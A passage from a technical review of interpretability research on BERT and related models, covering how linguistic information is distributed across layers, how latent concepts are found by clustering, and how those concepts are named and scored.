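| Tree depth (6) | later | same | later | later | later |
| Top constituents (7) | later | earlier | same | later | later |
| Bigram shift (9) | same | earlier | earlier | later | same |

Eight pairs agree with the claimed order (they are concordant), three contradict it (discordant), and four are ties. The correlation divides the difference between the first two numbers by a term that corrects for ties. Eight tasks make 28 pairs in total, of which 15 differ in linguistic level and 23 differ in best layer, so

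$$\tau = \frac{8 - 3}{\sqrt{15 \cdot 23}} = \frac{5}{18.57} = 0.269.$$

Both surface tasks peak before all eight of the others, which adds 16 concordant pairs. With them included, the correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{24 - 3}{\sqrt{31 \cdot 40}} = 0.596.$$

Most of the apparent order therefore comes from the surface tasks. A correlation of 0.269 is also easy to get by chance with so few tasks. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight tasks syntactic, 20 give a correlation at least this high.

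Small changes in accuracy can also change which layer is best for a task. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.7% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 11, so a tiny change could move its peak from the middle of the model to near the top. When Niu and colleagues assigned each task a different layer to maximize combined accuracy, the correlation was 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks.

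The task labels are also disputable. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense, subject number and object number are arguably syntactic or morphological. Moving these three tasks to the syntactic group makes the results fit the claimed order better, with ten concordant pairs, no discordant ones, and a correlation that rises to $10/\sqrt{12 \cdot 23} = 0.602$. However, this leaves only two semantic tasks, and choosing labels after seeing the results is a poor way to test a hypothesis. The SentEval results can't settle the question either way, because the answer depends heavily on which tasks count as semantic.

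### Late or just spread out?

Niu and colleagues compared the edge-probing study's two summary measures with the expected order of the eight tasks. The expected layer correlated strongly with that order ($r = 0.933$, $p = 0.0005$), but the center of gravity correlated only weakly with it ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$).

Another explanation for the strong result is that gains on semantic tasks are spread more evenly over the layers. Suppose one task improves by the same amount at each of 24 layers, and another improves equally over layers 1 to 6 and then stops. Their expected layers are 12.5 and 3.5, so the first task looks much later, although it gains as much at layer 1 as at layer 24. In the actual data, the unevenness of a task's gains correlated with the task order almost as strongly as the expected layer did ($r = -0.869$).

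The gains also show little sign of late semantic processing. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by gain and compared the ranking with depth. Gains tended to shrink with depth on every task, most clearly for parts of speech (0.659) and least for relations (0.261). They conclude that the results fit a different account equally well, in which BERT processes all three kinds of information in parallel throughout its layers, with semantic information spread more evenly.

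Their objection to averaging layer numbers seems less damaging than the problem of spread. An average that ignores spread would be misleading here even if layer numbers were a proper scale. Their own test also treats ranks as measurements, since a Pearson correlation assumes that tasks 1 to 8 are equally spaced.

### Looking at words as well as layers

Tenney and colleagues used the same mixing weights for every sentence. To find out whether the important layers vary from one sentence to the next, Niu and colleagues built a new probe, GridLoc. At each layer, it weights the word vectors and combines them into one. It then weights and combines the resulting vectors across layers and passes the result to a classifier. Both sets of weights depend on the sentence.

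They ran GridLoc on the ten SentEval tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded the weights after each of 30 rounds of training. The correlation between a task's linguistic level and its top layer was 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The 600 measurements per task make the result less dependent on a single training run, but the correlation is still based on only ten tasks, with the same debatable labels.

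The layer with the highest weight varied a good deal, which a single number for each task doesn't show. For tense, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.4 layers. For bigram shift, the standard deviation was 2.16 with one random seed and 0.78 with another.

The important words were much more stable. To predict tense, GridLoc focused on the verb or the piece of it that carries the ending. For subject number it focused on the subject, and for coordination inversion on the conjunction. It usually focused on the same word at every layer. The exception was tree depth, for which it focused on different parts of speech at different layers. Prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.19 on average, and nouns at layer 7.33. It is unclear how this helps to predict tree depth, but it is an example of information from one linguistic level being useful at quite different layers.

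The evidence still supports a contrast between surface information and everything else, but only in how easy the information is to extract. Surface properties remain in the upper layers. *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT* (Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) looked for the main directions in which BERT's vectors vary, without choosing any linguistic categories first. It used the vector of each sentence's root, which is usually the main verb. At layer 11, the most important direction accounted for 25% of the variation and correlated with sentence length at 0.57. The paper found little sign of general semantic categories there. This is consistent with the SentEval results, in which probes still predicted sentence length with 73.9% accuracy at the same layer.

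### Other languages and multilingual models

Both 2019 studies used English. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the edge-probing approach in Dutch with two 12-layer models, the Dutch BERTje and multilingual BERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. They probed for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. The order of the tasks was similar to that in English, but they judged this from the shapes of the curves and did not test it statistically.

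The multilingual model consistently peaked earlier than BERTje. A possible reason is that its last layers have to turn general representations back into specific tokens, which is harder with a large vocabulary shared between many languages.

Results also varied between word classes within a single task. De Vries and colleagues trained a part-of-speech probe on each layer of both models and examined the words that at least one of the 26 probes got wrong, about 15% of the test data. Performance on closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rose until about layer 6 and then stayed level. Among open classes, the probes recognised nouns early, performance on verbs kept improving for longer, and adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. The class predicted for a single word could also change and then change back. BERTje's probes identified "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking")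 as an adjective in the early and late layers, but mistook it for a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. A more semantic representation may have temporarily obscured its part of speech, since an adjective that refers to a language has something in common with a name.

### Different training objectives

The position of linguistic information also depends on what the model learned to predict. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh et al., 2021) compared BERT with two other 12-layer models. XLNet learns to predict tokens in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to detect tokens that another network has replaced.

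They avoided mixing weights because the vectors at XLNet's embedding layer are far shorter than those at its other layers, which can inflate that layer's weight. An earlier study had concluded from such weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues instead measured description length separately at each layer and expressed it as the factor by which the probe compresses the labels. These are the results for dependencies:

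| Model | Best layer | Compression at best layer | Compression at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8 | 15.25 | 11.06 |
| XLNet | 6 | 14.13 | 7.26 |
| ELECTRA | 8 | 16.15 | 13.62 |

Across five tasks, Fayyaz and colleagues found that linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. For dependencies, though, BERT and ELECTRA have the same best layer. ELECTRA has a deeper center of gravity because it loses much less in the last few layers.

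Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training objectives. BERT and XLNet have to produce specific tokens at the end, which is a fairly superficial task, whereas detecting a replaced token depends more on context. If so, the decline at the top of BERT results partly from how Google trained it. Further training can also change these results. After the models were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, XLNet's compression for dependencies at layer 12 fell from 7.26 to 3.08, while BERT's fell only from 11.06 to 9.76.

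### Different definitions of the same task

Linguists have several systems for labelling semantic roles. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested whether the choice of system affects which layers a probe uses. They compared three systems on the same sentences in multilingual BERT:

- PropBank uses a few numbered roles and stays close to syntax. The English data had 5 labels.
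- VerbNet groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour and uses general roles such as "agent" and "instrument". It had 23 labels.
- FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe and has specific roles such as "buyer" and "seller". It had 189 labels.

The probe received one vector for the verb and one for the participant, each with its own weights for mixing the layers. For participants, the weights in all three systems were highest on the layers that were also useful for dependencies. For verbs, the same was true of English PropBank, but VerbNet and FrameNet put more weight on lower layers, which contain information about word identity. This makes sense because roles in VerbNet and FrameNet depend on which group the verb belongs to. But if the usual order held, FrameNet would have put more weight on higher layers, since it is the most semantic of the three.

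PropBank gave different results in English and German. The German results resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet, probably because the German annotations came from a corpus originally labelled with FrameNet. German PropBank's numbered roles are consistent within each type of situation, while the English ones are assigned independently of the verb. A study that used only one of these datasets could easily have attributed its result to BERT or to the language.

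### Later work on BERT

*Derivational Probing* (2025) examines the order in which the parts of a syntax tree become readable in BERT. It trains probes to find a linear transformation that makes the distance between two words' vectors match the number of steps between them in the tree. The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside small phrases, such as the subject, had a lower expected layer than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, so depth differs even within syntax. This suggests that BERT builds sentences from the bottom up, although a high expected layer could again partly reflect improvement spread over many layers.

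*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) revives the original claim without using probes. Penn also co-wrote the 2022 reappraisal. The paper calls a token a repelling magnet if the vectors of other tokens in the text that point in a similar direction tend to be shorter, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be longer. In BERT's early layers, the strong magnets are repelling and are mostly function words such as "the" and "was". Attracting magnets become the majority in the late layers. The early link with function words also appears in the four decoders the paper studies.

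They then fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging and on sentiment, and replaced the vectors of strong magnets with zeros. Removing the early repelling magnets reduced tagging accuracy from 91% to below 10% but had little effect on sentiment. Removing the late attracting magnets reduced sentiment accuracy but had little effect on tagging.

This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it changes the model's behaviour, but two tasks are limited evidence for a claim about syntax and semantics. Tagging requires a correct label for every word, including the function words whose vectors were removed, whereas sentiment classification requires only one label for the whole text and depends little on words like "the". Function words are also among the most frequent words in English, so the early layers may be separating words by frequency, which is a surface property.

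## How are concepts discovered without labels?

Most attempts to find concepts without labels use clustering, which groups hidden representations by distance. In an earlier method that falls between probing and clustering, researchers supply a single yes-or-no distinction, and a classifier learns to divide the "yes" cases into types.

### Types from a yes-or-no task

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, trained edge probes to tell named entities from other noun phrases. The training data did not indicate whether an entity was a person, a place or a date. Each probe had 32 latent classes and computed a score for each:

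$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i x}\right),$$

where $x$ is the probe's vector for the phrase, $W_i$ holds the learned weights of class $i$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. One high score is enough for a "yes", so different classes can specialise in different kinds of entity. Michael and colleagues then put each entity in its highest-scoring class and compared the classes with standard entity types.

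This formula allows the probe to put every entity in one class, so they added two terms to the training objective. One rewards spreading the entities evenly over the classes, and the other rewards assigning each entity to a single class with high probability. With only the first term, the probe spread its probability for a typical entity over about 31 of the 32 classes. With only the second, it put everything in one class. With both, it used the equivalent of seven classes and usually gave one class a high probability for each entity, but its accuracy on the yes-or-no task fell from 96% to 88%.

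The probe on ELMo recovered a clear class of people, scoring 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the probe on BERT scored 0.48 because it mixed people with places and nationalities. The BERT probe did better on dates, scoring 0.70 against 0.38 for ELMo. Both probes grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger numbers apart, whereas the standard types separate numbers like "three" from ordinals like "third".

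For semantic roles, the probes used the equivalent of 19 classes on BERT and 22 on ELMo, compared with 9 in the annotations. They mostly split PropBank's core roles, whose meaning varies from verb to verb.

A category that emerges in this way is good evidence of structure in the representations, since nobody supplied it, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a missing category is only weak evidence that such structure is absent. The yes-or-no task also influences which categories appear. The probe mixes all the layers, so its results can't be attributed to any one layer.

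### Clustering BERT's vectors

Dalvi and colleagues did without the task and clustered the vectors directly.

1. They took 250,000 random sentences, about 5 million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news.
2. They removed closed-class words and filtered the rest by frequency, which left about 210,000 word occurrences.
3. They ran the sentences through the 12-layer BERT and saved one vector per occurrence from the embedding layer and from each layer above it.
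4. They sorted the vectors of each layer separately into 1,000 clusters.
5. They showed a sample of the clusters from the last layer to annotators.

The fourth step uses agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Every vector starts as its own cluster. The algorithm merges the two clusters that are cheapest to merge, and repeats this until the chosen number of clusters, $K$, remains. Ward's criterion defines the cost of merging clusters $A$ and $B$ as

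$$\text{cost}(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of vectors in $A$ and $\mu_A$ is their average, called the centroid. The cost equals the increase in the total squared distance between the vectors and the centroids of their clusters.

Take the points 1, 2, 6, 7 and 20 on a line. Joining 1 with 2 costs $\tfrac{1 \cdot 1}{2} \cdot 1^2 = 0.5$, and so does joining 6 with 7. The centroids of these pairs are 1.5 and 6.5, so the next options are:

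- joining {1, 2} with {6, 7}, which costs $\tfrac{2 \cdot 2}{4} \cdot 5^2 = 25$
- joining {6, 7} with 20, which costs $\tfrac{2 \cdot 1}{3} \cdot 13.5^2 = 121.5$
- joining {1, 2} with 20, which costs $\tfrac{2 \cdot 1}{3} \cdot 18.5^2 \approx 228.2$

The algorithm joins the two pairs, leaving 20 by itself. It stops here if $K = 2$, but would have stopped before this merge if $K = 3$.

The fraction in the formula makes large clusters less likely to merge. The formula gives 0.5 for two single vectors at a distance of 1, but 50 for two clusters of 100 vectors each whose centroids are equally far apart. A large category, such as surnames, may therefore end up in several clusters even if its vectors form one continuous mass.

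### What annotators saw in the last layer

Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1%) meaningful. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Raw agreement was about 92%, but two people who each said "yes" to 87% of the clusters at random would agree 78% of the time. The kappa is somewhat inflated because it was calculated by comparing each annotator with the final consolidated answer, which that annotator had helped produce, rather than with the other annotators.

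The annotators used 174 different labels: 152 semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic (first word of a sentence). The instructions told them to look for a semantic name first, then a syntactic one, then anything else. Semantic labels can also be very specific, with separate ones for cricket, rugby and characters from *Game of Thrones*. For both reasons, the label counts don't show that almost all of BERT's concepts are semantic. When Dalvi and colleagues automatically compared all 1,000 clusters with standard tag sets, 297 matched a part-of-speech tag and only 96 matched a semantic tag. Both kinds of description can be correct for the same cluster, since the names of baseball players, for example, are also proper nouns.

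Many of the clusters divide words more finely than any standard tag set. Some contain expressions for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, land animals, or sea animals. The percentage and money clusters from the first section are siblings in the merge tree, so they merge into a single cluster of decimal numbers. The annotators also judged whether sibling clusters made sense when combined, and the combination made sense for 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%).

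Some clusters reflect social stereotypes. One grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", although the sentences did not indicate whether the workers were women. Another grouped names by the region or religion that people associate with them. It included "Musa", even though the sentence only listed footballers who had received bookings and did not indicate anyone's origin. Dalvi and colleagues warn that a system for approving loans, for example, should not depend on such a group. The clusters show that the association is present in the vectors, but not whether it affects BERT's predictions.

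### From clusters to a dataset

The annotated clusters contain only a small part of the news collection. To get more examples, Dalvi and colleagues first assigned new words to the cluster with the nearest centroid. This worked poorly because many clusters were irregular in shape, so a word could belong to one cluster and still lie closer to the centroid of another. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on 90% of the annotated data, and its precision on the remaining 10% was 75%. To reduce errors, they kept a label only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.97.

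They applied the classifier to 2 million more sentences to produce the BERT ConceptNet dataset, which has 997,195 labelled words, or about 5,700 for each of the 174 labels. The downloadable version is larger, with 219 concepts and 1.7 million labelled words, according to the *BERT Concept Net* page of QCRI, the institute that released it.

The labels describe how BERT groups words and are not necessarily true of the people or things in the sentences. In one sample on the page, "Alam often critiques the government", the label for "Alam" includes "Muslim name", although the sentence gives no information about Alam's religion. Researchers can use the dataset to study BERT's associations, but treating it as an ordinary dictionary of categories would be risky.

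### Replacing hierarchical clustering with K-means

Hierarchical clustering needs the distance between every pair of vectors. For 200,000 vectors, that is about 20 billion distances, or 160 GB if each takes eight bytes. Dalvi and colleagues put the total memory requirement at about 400 GB. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of vectors, a million vectors would need about 25 times as much memory.

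Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared this method with two cheaper ones. K-means starts with $K$ provisional centroids, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. On the five points above, with $K = 2$ and provisional centroids at 1 and 2, the clusters change as follows:

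$$\{1\}, \{2,6,7,20\} \;\to\; \{1,2\}, \{6,7,20\} \;\to\; \{1,2,6\}, \{7,20\} \;\to\; \{1,2,6,7\}, \{20\}.$$

K-means reaches the same result as Ward's criterion here without comparing the points with one another. On real data it can settle on a poor solution, so Hawasly and colleagues ran it from ten starting points.

The Leaders algorithm still uses hierarchical clustering but reduces the number of vectors first. It goes through the vectors once and groups each with an earlier vector if the two are closer than a set threshold. Ward's method then clusters the group averages. In the table, $N$ is the number of vectors, $D$ their number of dimensions, $M$ the number of vectors left after the first pass of Leaders, and $I$ the number of rounds of K-means.

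| Algorithm | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | $O(N^2(D + \log N))$ | $O(N^2)$ |
| Leaders | $O(N^2)$ for the first pass, then $O(M^2(D + \log M))$ | $O(M^2)$ |
| K-means | $O(NKDI)$ | $O(N(D+K))$ |

To compare the quality of the clusters, Hawasly and colleagues used versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned to predict three sets of tags. Alignment is the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words have the same tag, and coverage is the share of tags that at least one cluster matches. (The next section gives the formulas.) CCG tags specify how a word combines with its neighbours into phrases. These are the results for the last layer, with $K = 600$:

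| Tags | Method | Words | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Hierarchical | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% |
| | K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% |
| | K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| CCG | Hierarchical | 222,000 | 67.2% | 22.6% |
| | K-means | 222,000 | 70.5% | 23.6% |
| | K-means | 923,000 | 76.8% | 25.9% |
| Semantic | Hierarchical | 223,000 | 46.8% | 50.7% |
| | K-means | 223,000 | 58.8% | 59.7% |
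| | K-means | 797,000 | 68.0% | 67.2% |

On equal data, K-means produced purer clusters than hierarchical clustering for all three sets of tags. With about four times as much data, both of its scores improved further. For parts of speech, hierarchical clustering took 13.8 hours of processor time and used 450 GB of memory for 245,000 words, while K-means took 9 hours and used 13.6 GB for 906,000. Leaders also processed the full data but needed 421 GB. Its scores were usually between those of the other two methods, although it had the highest alignment for CCG tags in layers 10 and 11.

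The success of K-means is surprising because assigning words to the nearest centroid had worked badly for BERT ConceptNet. K-means always assigns words this way, so it can't produce the irregular clusters that caused the problem. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since it brings words with the same tag together in the top layers, and alignment in the upper layers was much higher in these models than in the original BERT. The comparison shows that K-means is better at recovering groups that training has already separated. It is weaker evidence about finding unknown concepts in a model without fine-tuning.

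*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests K-means by a different standard and also introduces a method that uses a small network. The network learns 400 code vectors, replaces each hidden representation with the nearest code, and tries to reconstruct the original from it. Words with the same code form a concept. On 500,000 vectors from the decoder Qwen2.5-3B, this method used 2.5 GB of memory and K-means used 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger samples.

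Three language models then judged which method's clusters best explained how a model had classified a text. The new method ranked best in eight of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, hierarchical clustering in three and K-means in one. Among the combinations that used RoBERTa, Llama 2 or Qwen2.5, the judges agreed with one another least on the one K-means won. K-means reliably saves memory, but whether its clusters are better depends on what researchers want from them.

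### A trial on Llama 2

The lower compute requirement let Hawasly and colleagues try a larger decoder, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it on tags. At layer 20, 27.5% of the K-means clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, and the clusters covered 25 of the 45 tags (55.56%). They then removed words that occurred fewer than five or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data. The share of clusters that matched a tag fell to 22.17%, and coverage fell to 13 tags (28.89%).

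They conclude that filtering the data to save memory can remove much of the linguistic structure. Some of this loss is almost unavoidable, because tags such as "determiner" consist mainly of very frequent words, and a cluster can't match a tag whose words have been removed. They did not report results for a random half of the data, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from having less data and how much from removing particular words.

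### How the choices affect the clusters

Frequency filtering also makes the BERT results harder to interpret. Dalvi and colleagues write that they dropped words that occurred only once or more than ten times, which leaves only rare words. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) applies the same clustering to seven models, with the same amount of text from the same news collection, but describes a different filter. It drops words with fewer than ten occurrences, which leaves only more common words, and keeps at most ten occurrences of each.

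Several people worked on both studies, so one description may be inaccurate. The labels for BERT's clusters include one for months of the year, whose names must occur far more than ten times in 5 million tokens of news. This suggests Dalvi and colleagues limited how many occurrences of frequent words they used, rather than removing those words.

Researchers also choose the number of clusters, $K$, by hand. The elbow method increases $K$ until further clusters bring little improvement. The silhouette method checks whether vectors are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Neither method gave reliable results in the two studies, where researchers chose 1,000 clusters as a balance between very large and very small ones. Sajjad and colleagues report that their findings are not sensitive to this number.

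That may be true of the overall trends, but $K$ still determines which concepts appear. At one value, BERT has separate concepts for percentages and money, while at a lower value it has one for decimal numbers. Since three-quarters of the clusters also made sense when combined with a sibling, there is probably no single correct level of detail, and the number of concepts in a layer depends on $K$ as well as the model.

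All the clustering methods here also put each word occurrence in exactly one cluster, whereas concepts overlap. For example, a German footballer's first name at the start of a sentence is a first name, a German name, a football term and a sentence-initial word. An annotator can give its cluster all four labels, but the algorithm can't also put the word in a cluster of everything German and another of all sentence-initial words.

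### Would static or random vectors do as well?

Words that look alike or mean similar things already have similar vectors before the first layer. Clusters, like probes, therefore need to be compared with static vectors and ideally with an untrained model. Dalvi and colleagues, Sajjad and colleagues, and Hawasly and colleagues include no untrained model in their main results. The first two groups did cluster the embedding layer, which provides a static baseline for their automatic comparisons with tag sets. Michael and colleagues also tested static vectors, and the resulting classes contained almost no information about the standard categories.

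*Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations* (Fu and Lapata, 2022) provides the most informative baselines. It uses a trained model rather than clustering. The model assigns every word in a collection of newsgroup posts to one of 2,000 states, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence from the sequence of states. A state matches a label if at least 90% of its word occurrences have that label.

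| Source of the states | States matching a part of speech | Share of word occurrences in those states | States matching a BERT ConceptNet label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position vectors only | 3 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Random vectors | 392 | 53.0% | 334 |
| BERT's embedding layer | 673 | 65.3% | 275 |
| BERT's last layer | 804 | 53.2% | 628 |

BERT's last layer has about twice as many matching states as the random vectors, but the matching states account for almost the same share of word occurrences in both cases. Fu and Lapata attribute the result for random vectors to the decoder, which is powerful enough to reconstruct sentences even from random states. Word frequency may also contribute, since a state consisting mostly of occurrences of "the" matches "determiner" whatever the vectors represent.

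Limiting how often each word can occur has a drawback, but it would also make this shortcut less of a concern for the BERT clusters. If every word had at most ten occurrences, an average cluster of 210 occurrences would contain at least 21 different words.

Context does change the groups. The dollar sign shares a state with "size", "type" and "number" in the embedding layer, and with "money", "cost" and "pay" in the last layer. But when Fu and Lapata asked people to judge the states that matched no existing label, those from the embedding layer were about as easy to interpret as those from the last. Of the word occurrences in these unmatched states, 11.4% were in uninterpretable states for the embedding layer and 14.3% for the last layer. Static vectors might therefore have scored close to the 87.1% that annotators gave BERT's last layer.

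## How are discovered concepts named, and how good are the names?

A clustering algorithm produces unnamed groups of words. A person can read each group and label it, a program can match it to human-defined concepts, or a language model can describe it. Human annotation is slow, and matching can find only categories that are already on a list. Language models can label thousands of groups in free text, but their descriptions are often too broad, and the usual tests don't always reveal this.

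### Labels from people

*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform on which linguists labelled BERT's clusters. The platform shows each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words larger, alongside the sentences the words came from. Annotators can also look words up on Google without leaving it.

If annotators judge a cluster meaningful, they choose an existing label or write a new one. If the cluster also makes sense combined with its sibling, they label the combined group too. For example, a cluster of US rock bands and a cluster of UK rock bands would together be labeled "rock bands". Annotators agreed about as well on which siblings to combine (kappa of 0.64) as on which clusters were meaningful.

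The labels are hierarchical, so ice hockey appears as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and a researcher who needs less detail can stop at "sport". The list of labels was empty at the start, and annotators could see the labels from earlier rounds. This saves time and prevents needless synonyms, but annotators may have reused a familiar label where a new one would have fitted better.

The main problem with human labeling is the amount of work it takes. In the study by Dalvi and colleagues, people labeled 279 clusters, all from the last layer, which were only about 2% of the clusters from all layers. Labels from one layer can't show how concepts change from layer to layer, so most comparisons between layers rely on automatic matching.

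### Matching clusters to known categories

To match clusters automatically, researchers first tag every word in the data with human-defined concepts, such as parts of speech. A cluster is aligned with a concept if at least a share $\theta$ of its words have that tag:

$$\frac{|C_e \cap C_h|}{|C_e|} \geq \theta,$$

where $C_e$ is the set of words in the cluster and $C_h$ the set of words with the tag.

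If 19 of the 20 words in a cluster are past-tense verbs, their share is $19/20 = 0.95$, so the cluster is aligned with "past-tense verb" at both $\theta = 0.90$ and $\theta = 0.95$. With 18 past-tense verbs, the share would be 0.90, and the cluster would be aligned only at the lower threshold. Dalvi et al. and Sajjad et al. used a threshold of 0.90, while Hawasly et al. used 0.95.

The rule also works for categories unrelated to grammar. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) applied it to models trained to classify sentences by sentiment. They called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences labelled positive.

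Very small clusters can match a label by accident. For example, Sajjad and colleagues note that a cluster containing only "good" and "great" matches "adjective" perfectly. Dividing the data into many such clusters would raise the alignment score without revealing anything about the model. Durrani and colleagues therefore count only clusters with more than five different words, as do Hawasly and colleagues.

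Errors in the tags have the opposite effect. Sajjad and colleagues tagged their news data with classifiers whose accuracy on test data was 96.7% for parts of speech and 94.9% for CCG tags. Even in a perfectly pure cluster, errors in the CCG tags would on average use up about half of the 10% mismatch permitted at $\theta = 0.90$, and all of the 5% permitted at 0.95. The classifiers were also built on BERT, so their mistakes may match BERT's own groupings, which would make BERT's clusters look purer than they are.

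The result also depends on how detailed the categories are. When Sajjad and colleagues merged the parts of speech into broader classes, such as one class for all verbs, the share of BERT's clusters that matched a category rose from 13% to 42%. One cluster that had matched nothing before contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. Another mixed place names with adjectives derived from them. A cluster without a match may therefore have a clear meaning that the list of categories doesn't include.

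### The wrong denominator

The formula printed in Sajjad and colleagues' paper differs from the one above in its denominator. It divides the number of words that the cluster and the human-defined concept share by $J$, which the paper defines as the number of words in the human-defined concept. The version in the conference proceedings has the same denominator.

If the data contained 2,000 different past-tense verbs, the example cluster would score $19/2{,}000 = 0.0095$ instead of 0.95. A cluster would need 1,800 of these verbs to be aligned at $\theta = 0.90$. The clusters in the study average about 250 word occurrences, so hardly any could match a large category, and the reported 13% for parts of speech would be impossible to explain.

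The intended denominator is almost certainly the size of the cluster. The "good" and "great" example works only with this denominator, and the explanation given in the appendix for the match is that more than 90% of the words in the cluster are adjectives. Later papers also support this reading, since Durrani and colleagues redefine $J$ as the size of the first of the two concepts being compared, and Hawasly and colleagues explicitly divide by the size of the cluster.

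### Alignment and coverage

A method could score well on alignment by producing hundreds of clusters of proper nouns and nothing else. Hawasly and colleagues therefore average alignment and coverage:

$$\lambda_\theta = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{aligned clusters}}{\text{all clusters}} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\text{matched concepts}}{\text{all human-defined concepts}}.$$

Their best result for parts of speech came from K-means on the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT, with an alignment of 68.3% (about 410 of 600 clusters) and a coverage of 75.5% (about 34 of 45 tags). The combined score is $(0.683 + 0.755)/2 = 0.719$, which agrees with the 0.72 they report.

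The average can hide large differences. K-means scored 0.51 for CCG tags, close to the 0.54 that hierarchical clustering scored for parts of speech, but its coverage was less than half as high. Most CCG clusters are pure, but most CCG tags have no cluster of their own, so it is better to report the two numbers separately.

Coverage is also a weaker requirement than its name suggests, because it uses the same fraction as alignment, with the size of the cluster as the denominator. The example cluster would be enough to cover "past-tense verb" even if the other 1,981 past-tense verbs were scattered over clusters that match no tag. A coverage of 75.5% means that three-quarters of the tags have at least one pure cluster, not that the model groups three-quarters of the words by tag.

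(Terminology varies here as well. Sajjad and colleagues use "coverage" in one of their tables for the share of clusters that match a concept, which is alignment in the sense used here.)

### Labels from ChatGPT

Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, had ChatGPT label clusters from five models and asked people to judge the labels. The judges found 244 of 269 labels acceptable (90.7%) and considered 75.1% of those accurate, or about 68% of all the labels. ChatGPT's label was at least as good as the human one in 75.5% of cases.

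These results suggest that ChatGPT is a reasonable substitute for annotators when there are too many clusters for people to label. But the judges often disagreed about which labels were accurate. It is easier to agree that a label fits than to agree on how specific it should be. Their agreement on accuracy was 0.34 in the paper's table and 0.31 in its text, far below the 0.61 that Dalvi and colleagues reported for whether a cluster was meaningful.

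The labels are available in QCRI's *Transformers Concept Net*, which contains 39,000 concepts from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT. Each model has 600 clusters for its embedding layer and 600 for each of the 12 layers above it. One cluster from layer 9 of ALBERT is labeled "Political Figures", and one from layer 12 of BERT is labeled "Geographic Locations in California". The download also includes the original sentences, so users can check a label against the words in context.

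Such checks are worthwhile because the number of labels people judged is less than 1% of the number in the dataset. BERT ConceptNet, the main collection of human labels, covers only BERT's last layer, so it can't be used to directly check labels for earlier layers, where groups based on spelling may be more common. Feldhus and Kopf ask whether language models tend to produce simple descriptions, such as "names of cities", and miss relations such as agreement between subject and verb. If the models do, automatic labels would make every layer look more semantic than it is.

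Matching and free labeling can also complement each other. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) matches clusters of program code to predefined syntactic labels and uses people and language models to find semantic ones.

### Describing neurons and dictionary features

Researchers have to find out which texts a neuron or dictionary feature responds to, because it has no list of members. Its activation is a number that indicates how strongly it responds to a given token. The standard method is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the excerpts with the highest activations, and ask a second language model what the excerpts have in common. The answer might be "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Feldhus and Kopf trace this method to a 2023 project in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

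OpenAI tested these descriptions by simulation. A language model receives the description and some new text, and predicts the activation at each token. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines the resulting score for a description $E$ of neuron $n$ as

$$\text{Score}(E) = \operatorname{Corr}\big(\hat{a}_n(x \mid E),\, a_n(x)\big),$$

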